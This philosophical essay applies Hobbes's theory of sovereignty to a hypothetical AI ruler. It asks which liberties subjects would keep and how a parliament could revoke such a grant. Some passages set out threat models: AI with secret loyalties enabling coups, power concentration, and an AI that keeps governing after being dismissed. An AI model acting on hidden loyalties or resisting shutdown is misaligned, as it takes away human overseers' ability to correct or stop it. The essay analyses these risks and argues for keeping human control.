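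Samuel Hammond, who wrote a series of essays on AI and Leviathan, argued for a "bounded leviathan" that humanity could still control. Convergence pointed out that malicious or unwise people could exploit those controls. If a committee can switch off the enforcer, a group that wants to build a forbidden AI only has to capture or deceive the committee.

### Proposals since 2025

One reader who replied to Convergence favored an AI Leviathan, arguing that a moratorium cannot last because better algorithms may eventually let a laptop run a model capable of killing most of humanity. The reader thought only an AI Leviathan could prevent that and still leave humanity free to expand beyond Earth.

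Several other proposals aim to avoid a single ruler. In Second Best's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond hoped that liberal democracies could show a third way between anarchy and an AI Leviathan by changing their institutions. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, discusses a plan for "mutual assured AI malfunction", which its proposers modelled on nuclear deterrence. States would detect and deter one another's attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In Hobbes's terms, this would leave states in their natural condition but aim to keep them nearly equal, so that none becomes too strong for the others to resist.

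Two works use the language of the social contract, but neither makes an AI the ruler. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats AI agents more like subjects. It proposes public rules, outside the agents' own code, with predictable penalties for breaking them, and tests such rules on AI agents competing in simulated markets. *Against Coercion* (2026) would make AI agents citizens who pay taxes and bear legal liability, partly to reduce existential risk.

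These alternatives do not remove the problem, since someone could gain overwhelming power through AI without calling it a Leviathan. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The figure assumes superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and rests largely on the author's gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their governments could see the danger and stop them. The estimate excludes an AI that escapes human control, but if people stay in control, it suggests an AI-backed sovereign is more likely to be a ruler already in office than the head of a company.

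### Near-equality and irresistible power

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are nearly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with allies. Suppose an AI Leviathan wrongly concludes that Nora, a hospital programmer, is training a forbidden model in her cellar, and sends machines to kill her. The AI has no body that she could stab while it slept, and copies of it run in many places. If it also reads everyone's messages, she cannot plot or gather allies without its knowledge.

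Nora is as strong and clever as before. But *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field, 2014) cites Hobbes's early remark that one person's power hinders the effects of another's, so that only the excess of one over the other counts. If two people race for an apple, the slower one can run but cannot get it. Against a much stronger opponent, Nora's abilities may have no effect.

Hobbes did not expect any human being to have as large an advantage as the AI ruler's. In chapter 14, he says that without a government people discover an inequality of power only "by the event of battle". A weaker person may therefore have some reason to fight, but Nora has much less if she can foresee the result.

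In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers a ruler whom nobody could resist. By nature, everyone had a right to rule everyone else, but nobody was strong enough to use it. People therefore gave up that right for their own safety and set up a sovereign by consent. If one man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule the others "according to his own discretion". Hobbes concludes that God's right to rule comes from his omnipotence, not from any gratitude we owe him for creating us.

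Hobbes was writing about God in chapter 31, so applying the passage to AI is an inference. Computers need electricity, chips and repairs, and an AI Leviathan could have weaknesses that nobody has found yet, so its power might be overwhelming but not irresistible. But if people had no practical way to resist it, the passage suggests that it could rule without their consent.

The reasoning of chapter 21 depends on the words and purpose of submission, so it would be undermined if nobody had submitted. There would be no words to interpret, and Hugh, the frightened weaver, could not say that an overseas war went beyond what he had agreed to.

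In *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that people have only the obligations they take on by some act of their own. If people never submitted to an overwhelmingly powerful AI ruler, they would owe it nothing. Like captives in chains, they could resist by any means they can, and they could help one another do so. A ruler that relied on strength alone would thus leave people with more liberties than a sovereign by covenant would.

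*De Cive* supports the opposite conclusion. Hobbes says there that people are obliged to obey God because they are weak, since someone who despairs of resisting a stronger power has to yield to it. He asks anyone who finds this hard to accept to imagine two omnipotent beings, neither of whom would be bound to obey the other. By this reasoning, Nora's helplessness could itself oblige her to obey.

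Even so, it could hardly oblige her to stand still while the machines killed her. People yield to a stronger power because they hope to fare better by yielding. A farmer who hands over his grain to a raider may hope to keep his life. Nora's weakness likewise gives her a reason to obey most orders, but not this one, because she can gain nothing by giving up her life.

### A liberty that only removes blame

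Nora's right to resist therefore seems to survive, whether or not she agreed to be ruled. If she did agree, Hobbes's argument from the lesser evil does not help her when the machines cannot miss, because she will die whether or not she resists. But the argument from purpose does not depend on her chances of survival, and a stronger ruler has less need of her promise not to resist.

A subject who runs to save her life does no injustice, even if she fails to escape. Her right is a liberty that places no duty on the AI Leviathan, so it does her no injustice by killing her either. It might break the law of nature if she is innocent, but nobody on earth could hold it to that law.

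On the scaffold, Jack's right gave him little more than blamelessness. If it was worth having when his chance of escape was one in a thousand, it does not obviously become worthless when the chance falls to zero. Nora's family can still truthfully say that she wronged nobody, and that may matter a great deal to them.

A defender of absolute rule could go further and argue that AI makes the true liberties easier to grant. If machines can fight every war and carry out every punishment, refusing a dangerous or dishonourable task will never defeat the purpose of government. Hugh could stay at home even during an invasion, and no son would have to execute his father. Hobbes never considered this case, but his test implies that subjects may refuse more tasks when the ruler depends less on their help.

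The same change would take away most of what they could achieve by refusing.

### What kings needed from their subjects

Hobbes's sovereign has very little strength of his own. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, the subjects confer on him "so much power and strength" that he can frighten them all into keeping the peace. In chapter 18, Hobbes says that covenants are only words and breath without the public sword, and that the sword gets its force from the subjects' combined strength. When a king sends men to arrest a subject, he relies on their strength rather than his own.

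According to Field, Hobbes's early works treated the sovereign's power as the sum of the powers that subjects had transferred by covenant, but in *Leviathan* he distinguished the sovereign's authority from his effective power, which can rise and fall. Subjects may authorize everything a king does and still leave him too weak to do much.

In *Behemoth*, Hobbes writes that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". He applies this even to rulers who use an army to make people obey, asking "what shall force the army?" His example is the Turkish sultan Osman, whose own guards killed him.

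Sommerville (2003), in *Hobbes, Behemoth, Church-State Relations, and Political Obligation*, describes Hobbes's account of the English Civil War. Presbyterian preachers and ambitious members of Parliament drew people away from the king. The members of Parliament then outwitted the preachers, and Cromwell outwitted Parliament and used the army to take power. Each group lost control once it could no longer count on the people it had been using. Hobbes also retells an ancient story about Ethiopian priests who had persuaded their kings to commit suicide on the priests' orders. The priests needed no soldiers as long as the kings believed them, but one king, Ergamenes, stopped believing and had them killed.

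Rulers' dependence on people also supports Hobbes's case for giving rulers unlimited power. He expects readers to object that subjects would be miserable under such a ruler. At the end of chapter 18, he answers that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". He adds in chapter 19 that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight his enemies. Kings have often harmed their subjects anyway, but this usually hurt the kings to some extent too.

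This dependence gave the true liberties most of their practical worth, although Hobbes does not say so. Subjects could not force the king to respect these liberties, but he could harm his own interests by ignoring them. The king may hang Hugh for refusing to fight, but if he hangs every frightened man he will have no army. He may torture a witness who keeps silent, but he will learn more by offering a pardon and keeping his word. Even the rebels in the castle could hope for mercy, because the king wanted his millers and farmhands back at work.

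### Machines that fight, guard and work

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that people with money have needed other people's skill and labour throughout history, but that human-level AI and capable robots could end this dependence. A country's production, innovation and military strength would then no longer depend on its population. Carvalho thinks economic and political elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He notes that the advanced economies built their welfare states to head off the threat of revolution. Elites who did not fear revolution or need workers would have lost two reasons to pay for welfare.

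He also describes a way to punish disobedience without soldiers. Once people cannot work without AI, whoever controls the best systems can deny them access. The controllers could also make a person's AI perform slightly worse, and she might never be able to prove it. In Hobbes's terms, this is hard to resist because Nora may fight a machine that attacks her, but she has no attacker to fight when she gradually loses customers.

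Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast, and he is writing about human elites who own AI, not an AI that rules by itself. Some of his other fears would shrink if advanced AI became cheap enough for many companies to build. But he does not think elites need a monopoly on AI to stop depending on people, since cheap robots could replace soldiers and workers just as well as expensive ones.

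Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without supposing that anybody seizes power. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need weakens, and so do voting and consumer choice. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to taxpayers, and the same companies can influence what voters read. On this account, people could lose their influence through many small changes, each of which seemed sensible at the time.

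*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about sudden seizures of power. They point out that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, so a plan would fail if enough of these people refused to support it. AI could do their work instead. The authors worry in particular about AI systems that are loyal only to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful AI. The first worry gives a disturbing answer to Hobbes's question about what shall force the army, since soldiers that are machines built to obey one person would not need to be forced.

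Rulers also used to depend on officials they could not watch. Hammond cites a study which found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made distant agents easier to monitor. He expects AI to let governments see much more. A sheriff would find it harder to quietly let a prisoner go, or a clerk to deliberately lose a warrant, in a state where AI checks every file.

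Subjects' liberty to refuse becomes less effective as a ruler replaces them with machines. Suppose he needs any 100 of his 1,000 subjects to serve as soldiers, guards and clerks. He cannot govern if 901 of them refuse. If machines take over 90 of the jobs, he needs only ten willing people, so 991 have to refuse to stop him. If machines take over all 100, he can govern even if everyone refuses, though each subject still has the same right to do so.

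### Whom an AI ruler would still need

The calculation assumes that the machines obey and need no human help. In the near future, people would still have to make chips, run power stations and repair the robots, and some of them might be hard to replace. A strike by 50 engineers with rare skills could put more pressure on the ruler than a strike by 50,000 shop workers. But the engineers would lose this influence once machines could do their jobs, so the ruler would have a strong reason to automate those jobs quickly.

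If 25 people control an AI Leviathan, they need some way to stop any one of them from taking it over, and any of them may refuse to go along with a massacre. Hobbes's point that power rests on opinion would then apply to a very small group. Everyone else would depend on what these 25 thought of them and have little means of changing their minds.

*Against Coercion* predicts that AI agents with the standing of citizens would rationally refuse to serve as instruments for people acting in bad faith, and would choose only dealings that fit their own aims. If so, an AI soldier could refuse orders, as reluctant conscripts used to do. But Nora would be safe only if the soldier's own aims included her safety. Cromwell's army, for example, stopped taking orders from Parliament but did not hand power back to the people.

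A ruler can treat people well without needing them. A well-designed AI Leviathan might protect Nora because it gives weight to her life, as Hobbes hoped kings would do out of duty to God. It could even be more reliable than a king, who may neglect his subjects when he is drunk or frightened. But when a king needs his subjects, they can obstruct a bad policy even if they cannot argue him out of it, by working slowly, hiding from recruiters or refusing to inform on their neighbours. They would lose this leverage under an AI Leviathan that needed nobody, and would have to rely on its designers having got it right.

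Subjects of an overwhelmingly powerful AI ruler would still have the right to resist, in Hobbes's sense. Its value as a check on the ruler would depend on timing. While a government still needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers, they can refuse to cooperate until it accepts terms. Once it can do without them, they may still refuse, but it has no reason to bargain.

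## Liberties that a grant of governing power to AI would have to keep

People can bargain with an AI ruler only while it still needs them, so they would have to settle the terms of its rule before handing over power. Suppose Nora's country is drafting a charter that would let an AI system run its police, courts, welfare payments and army. The drafters have to decide which liberties the AI's subjects must keep.

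### Three answers

A strict Hobbesian would tell the drafters of the grant to write very little about liberties. Nobody can take on a duty to cooperate in their own destruction, so a clause requiring a subject to submit to execution would be void. This barely restricts the AI ruler, which would still have no duty to let the subject escape.

The agency answer, which suits Hampton's view of the ruler as an employee, requires the charter to keep a working power to withdraw the grant. Nora's parliament would need both a legal power to end the system's authority and some means of stopping the machines, since the legal power alone might not stop them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for something similar on 30 November 2026, when he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026),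 lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact", including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

Others think that some decisions should never be handed over, even if people could easily take the power back. Killing is the usual example, since dismissing the system afterwards does not bring anyone back to life. But people make fatal mistakes too, and if the system made fewer, the irreversibility of death would be a reason to let it decide. Those who oppose handing over these decisions therefore need to explain why a human should make them even when a machine would make them better.

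Hobbes has a rule about what a sovereign may not give away, though it protects the sovereign rather than the subjects. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he says that a sovereign who gives away command of the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, because he can no longer enforce their judgments. Such a grant is void unless he gives up sovereignty altogether. He may still appoint generals and judges who act on his authority. By this rule, Nora's parliament could employ the AI system as a minister. If it gave the system command of the army in the system's own right, either the grant would be void or parliament would no longer be sovereign.

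Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare five theories of the social contract, find that none is enough by itself for judging AI in government, and combine parts of several. Their principle that every public AI system must have a named authority who is legally accountable for it comes from Hobbes. They take revocability and the protection of basic rights from Locke, and infer that decisions affecting those rights should be reversible. They also take a limit on coercion from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, which they interpret to mean that people should have practical alternatives to dealing with the system.

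Hobbes is an odd source for accountability, because on his theory Nora would be the author of the AI system's mistakes if she had authorized the system. The requirement that an official answer to her must come from another theory. Hobbes is more useful on what subjects never agreed to do, a topic Chung and Schiff do not discuss.

A bare liberty is enough when Nora can achieve its purpose by using it on her own, but if she needs the ruler to provide something or refrain from doing something, the ruler must have a duty to her.

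### The means of life

Ben has diabetes and can't work. The state pays his rent and supplies his insulin through an automated pharmacy. One day the AI system confuses him with a man who has a job, and closes his account.

Like Hobbes's starving man, Ben does no injustice if he breaks into the pharmacy. The starving man could still get at somebody's bread in a famine, but if machines guard every pharmacy, Ben's liberty to take insulin won't keep him alive. He needs somebody to have a duty to supply it.

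For Hobbes, poor relief is a duty that the sovereign owes to God. Making it a duty to Ben requires a further premise, perhaps that whoever controls everything people need to live must answer to those people. Most people accept this about prisons, because prisoners can't go out and buy food.

Reversible decisions, which Chung and Schiff recommend, would help Ben only if the reversal came within days. The charter should therefore keep his supplies going until a person has checked the case. Suppose the system closes 5,000 accounts a month, 1,000 of them by mistake, and that each account pays £100 a week. If checking takes three weeks, keeping all the accounts open means paying £1.2 million a month to the 4,000 people who were not entitled to it. That is expensive, but it prevents 1,000 people from wrongly losing what they live on.

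Existing law gives Ben part of this protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by a machine and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and contest the result. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. So a government may automate decisions about Ben's benefits by passing such a law, and Article 22 doesn't require that his insulin continue in the meantime.

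The European Commission has proposed a change to Article 22 that, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, would turn a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. Ben would then have to hope that somebody enforced the rule, instead of pressing a claim himself. The EU's data protection authorities saw this danger and, according to the legal site Lexgo, want the text to say explicitly that individuals can invoke the article themselves.

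The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. But White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks on the final text must wait until the European Parliament has a position too. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the institutions agree.

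The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that decide who gets public benefits. Its overseers must be able to stop the system and to ignore or reverse its output. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these obligations were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation published that July postponed them to December 2027. Even then, oversight will help Ben only if the overseer has time to use these powers. An official who must approve 400 closures in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

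The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. States that ratify it must give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their human rights, and must let them complain to a competent authority. These rules would help Ben find out about the other man with the job. But like Article 22, they mainly give him a way to contest the decision, and he would still need insulin in the meantime.

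### Silence, when a system can infer guilt

The police system suspects Nora of training a forbidden AI model at home. She refuses to answer questions, but the system infers her guilt from her electricity bills, her purchases and the movements of her phone.

Nora has no duty to accuse herself, but Hobbes lets the sovereign look for evidence in other ways. A system can read her electricity bill without requiring her to do anything, so she has nothing to refuse. If it ordered her to wear a sensor that measured her pulse during questioning, she could refuse for the same reason she may refuse to speak.

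Whether Nora needs more than this depends on the purpose of a right to silence. If the purpose is to spare people the cruelty of having to condemn themselves, machine inference does no damage, because Nora never has to speak. If the purpose is to keep part of her life out of the government's reach, machine inference nearly defeats it. Hobbes's argument is about what she can be bound to do, so it supports the first, narrower purpose. A right to keep the government from knowing things needs a separate argument about privacy.

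Silence may also protect innocent people from conviction on bad evidence, and the strength of this reason depends on how reliable the inference is. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are training forbidden models, and the system flags 99% of the guilty and only 0.1% of the innocent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 99 | 1 |
| Innocent | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

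Only about one in a hundred of the people the system flags is guilty, even though it is accurate enough to sound almost infallible. That proportion would be much higher if the police used the system only on people they already had good reason to suspect.

The innocent people it flags will want to explain themselves. A woman with a huge electricity bill can clear her name by showing the police her pottery kiln. Once most innocent people do this, those who stay silent look guiltier. Nora keeps her liberty to stay silent, but using it hurts her more than it hurt Clare, whose questioners had less information.

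Silence would therefore remain useful only if the ruler had a duty not to punish anyone on an inference alone and to show the suspect how it reached its conclusion. Hobbes gives some support for a hearing, since he counts harm without one as hostility rather than punishment, but he never says the accused must see the evidence.

Hobbes offers more protection against punishment for predicted crimes. In chapter 27 he says that an intention to steal is a sin even if it never shows, because God sees people's thoughts. It becomes a crime only when it appears "by something done, or said", from which a human judge can infer it. If the system marks Nora as dangerous because she is a programmer who lives alone, there is no crime to punish, even if it guesses her intentions correctly.

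The AI Act draws a similar line. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It allows systems that help a person assess someone's part in a crime when there are already objective facts linked to the crime. So the Act would forbid the police to use software to single out Nora based on her job and way of life alone, but it could let them use software to compare her electricity bill with the power that a particular illegal model needed.

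### Refusing to use force

The AI system also calls up people to operate its drones. Hobbes would probably let Nora refuse, since an army of machines is unlikely to need her in particular. If she only wants to avoid killing anyone, a bare liberty to refuse is nearly enough. She would also want the charter to forbid the system from punishing her for refusing, which Hobbes never required of a sovereign.

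Her refusal does not protect the man the drone is following, because the system can fire without her. Human soldiers have sometimes protected people by refusing to shoot. To keep that protection, the charter would have to require a person to decide each time whether to kill.

Hobbes offers no argument for such a requirement. He wanted the state's armed force to obey the sovereign, and he might have welcomed soldiers who could not desert. Someone who wants to keep the decision in human hands could argue that soldiers' refusals prevent more wrongful deaths than their panic and cruelty cause. That argument depends on the facts, and it would favor machines if they turned out to kill far fewer civilians. Someone could instead argue that killing a person is wrong unless somebody takes responsibility for judging that he must die. This premise could hold even if machines made fewer mistakes, but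 many people would reject it if it meant more dead civilians.

Governments have not yet agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed. The talks require consensus, so any country can block a stronger text. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. Human control over the decision to kill therefore has some of the weakest legal protection, even though the case for it is stronger than for any other decision.

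Any future rule will also have to define what counts as a human decision. An operator who approves 200 targets in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each and will mostly follow the recommendations on the screen. Requiring a named person, as Chung and Schiff do, would at least show whom to blame. To protect the man targeted by the drone, that person would also need enough time to check who he is and the freedom to refuse without punishment.

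### Conscience

Hannah, a schoolteacher, believes that obeying a machine is idolatry. The system orders teachers to tell their pupils every morning that its judgments are just. Hobbes would let her say the words while believing the opposite, as he let Agnes bow to the idol.

A king couldn't see what his subjects believed, but an AI ruler might infer Hannah's beliefs from what she reads, whom she visits and how her face changes when she recites the words. If it then cut her pay for disbelief, she could still believe what she liked, but no longer safely.

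Here Hobbes supports a duty on the ruler as well as a liberty for the subject. In chapter 46 of *Leviathan*, he objects to extending the law, "which is the rule of actions only", to people's thoughts by questioning them about their opinions when their speech and actions already conform. He complains that people then suffer for telling the truth or lie out of fear. He says it is against the law of nature to force someone to accuse himself of opinions when the law does not forbid his actions.

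The system asks Hannah nothing, so it doesn't put her in quite this position. But if the law is a rule for actions, punishing her for a belief the system inferred is as much a mistake as punishing her for one she confessed. A king who makes this mistake answers only to God. To give Hannah a claim of her own, the charter must add that the system owes her a duty not to search for her beliefs or act on them.

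Hobbes makes an exception that affects Hannah as a teacher. He lets a ruler ask a prospective teacher whether he is willing to teach certain doctrines, and refuse him the job if he is not. So the system could dismiss Hannah for refusing to recite the words, but it could not go through her neighbour's reading to find out whether he agreed with her. Drafters who want Hannah to keep her job need to argue for a wider freedom of conscience than Hobbes's.

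The AI Act bans the use of biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by their religion or political opinions. This ban would not stop the system from inferring Hannah's beliefs from a list of the books she borrows, because the list is not biometric data.

### Withdrawing the grant

Hobbes denies that subjects can dismiss a sovereign, but he says the people can dismiss a lesser kind of ruler. In chapter 7 of *De Cive*, he considers a people who choose a ruler for a fixed term and keep the right to meet at set times during it. Such a ruler is only their chief officer, and they may remove him before his term ends. If they can't meet unless he summons them, Hobbes thinks they have lost their power to him.

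Hobbes compares a sovereign people between meetings to a sleeping king, who gives no orders but keeps his authority. In the same way, Nora's parliament could let the AI system govern from day to day and remain sovereign, provided that it could still meet and give orders.

The charter should therefore set the dates of parliament's meetings, so that members don't need the system's permission to assemble. It could also make the grant expire every two years unless parliament renews it. A member who worries about the system would then only have to withhold her vote, which is easier than organising a majority to remove a ruler already in office.

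None of this is enough if the AI keeps governing after parliament votes to dismiss it. Hobbes's warning about giving away the army applies here, because a parliament without force of its own can't enforce the dismissal. Parliament needs people who can shut down the computers and whom the AI cannot remove or lock out.

Parliament also needs another way to do the system's work. If the country has closed its welfare offices, switching the system off would cut off Ben's insulin, and members who wanted to get rid of the system might vote to keep it. Chung and Schiff make a related point about the right to leave a state in Locke, which assumes that people have somewhere else to go. They think the right means little when people cannot avoid automated welfare, tax and identity systems. As a precaution, human staff could run each service for a week every year, so that parliament would know whether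 it could manage without the machines.

### Whether a veto defeats the purpose

Hobbes would object that a ruler whom others can overrule is no sovereign. If parliament can switch the system off, whoever controls parliament has final authority, and rival parties have as much to fight over as before. The objection is stronger for an AI Leviathan, because somebody might need only a three-day shutdown to finish building a dangerous AI.

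The objection does not apply to most of the liberties in the charter. Nora can stay silent without overruling the police, Hannah can keep her beliefs without cancelling an order, and the system can still govern while it keeps Ben supplied with insulin.

The objection has more force against revocation, but the passage about the sleeping king is a partial answer. Hobbes needs somebody to have the final say, and a parliament can have it even if it seldom uses it. The charter would have to specify exactly who may vote and how many votes revocation requires, because a dispute over whether the system had been lawfully dismissed could start the war that people set up a sovereign to prevent.

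Keeping a veto is still risky. Suppose that over ten years the system has a 5% chance of turning on its subjects, and that there is a 2% chance of somebody misusing the veto with equally bad results. A veto that always worked would clearly be worth having. One that stopped a hostile system only 30% of the time would have a 1.5% chance of preventing a disaster and a 2% chance of causing one. With these figures, the veto has to work at least 40% of the time to be worth its risks.

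Nobody can yet give the real figure for a very powerful system. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof that they will work for stronger systems.

Lock-in is more likely if the system might be impossible to stop, though someone who favours an AI Leviathan could take the same doubt as a reason to leave out the veto, since the veto might bring only the risk of misuse. Nora's country wants better policing and welfare and faces no immediate catastrophe, so it would be safer to keep the army out of the grant. Parliament could then try the system in the welfare office, where human staff can still take over if it fails.
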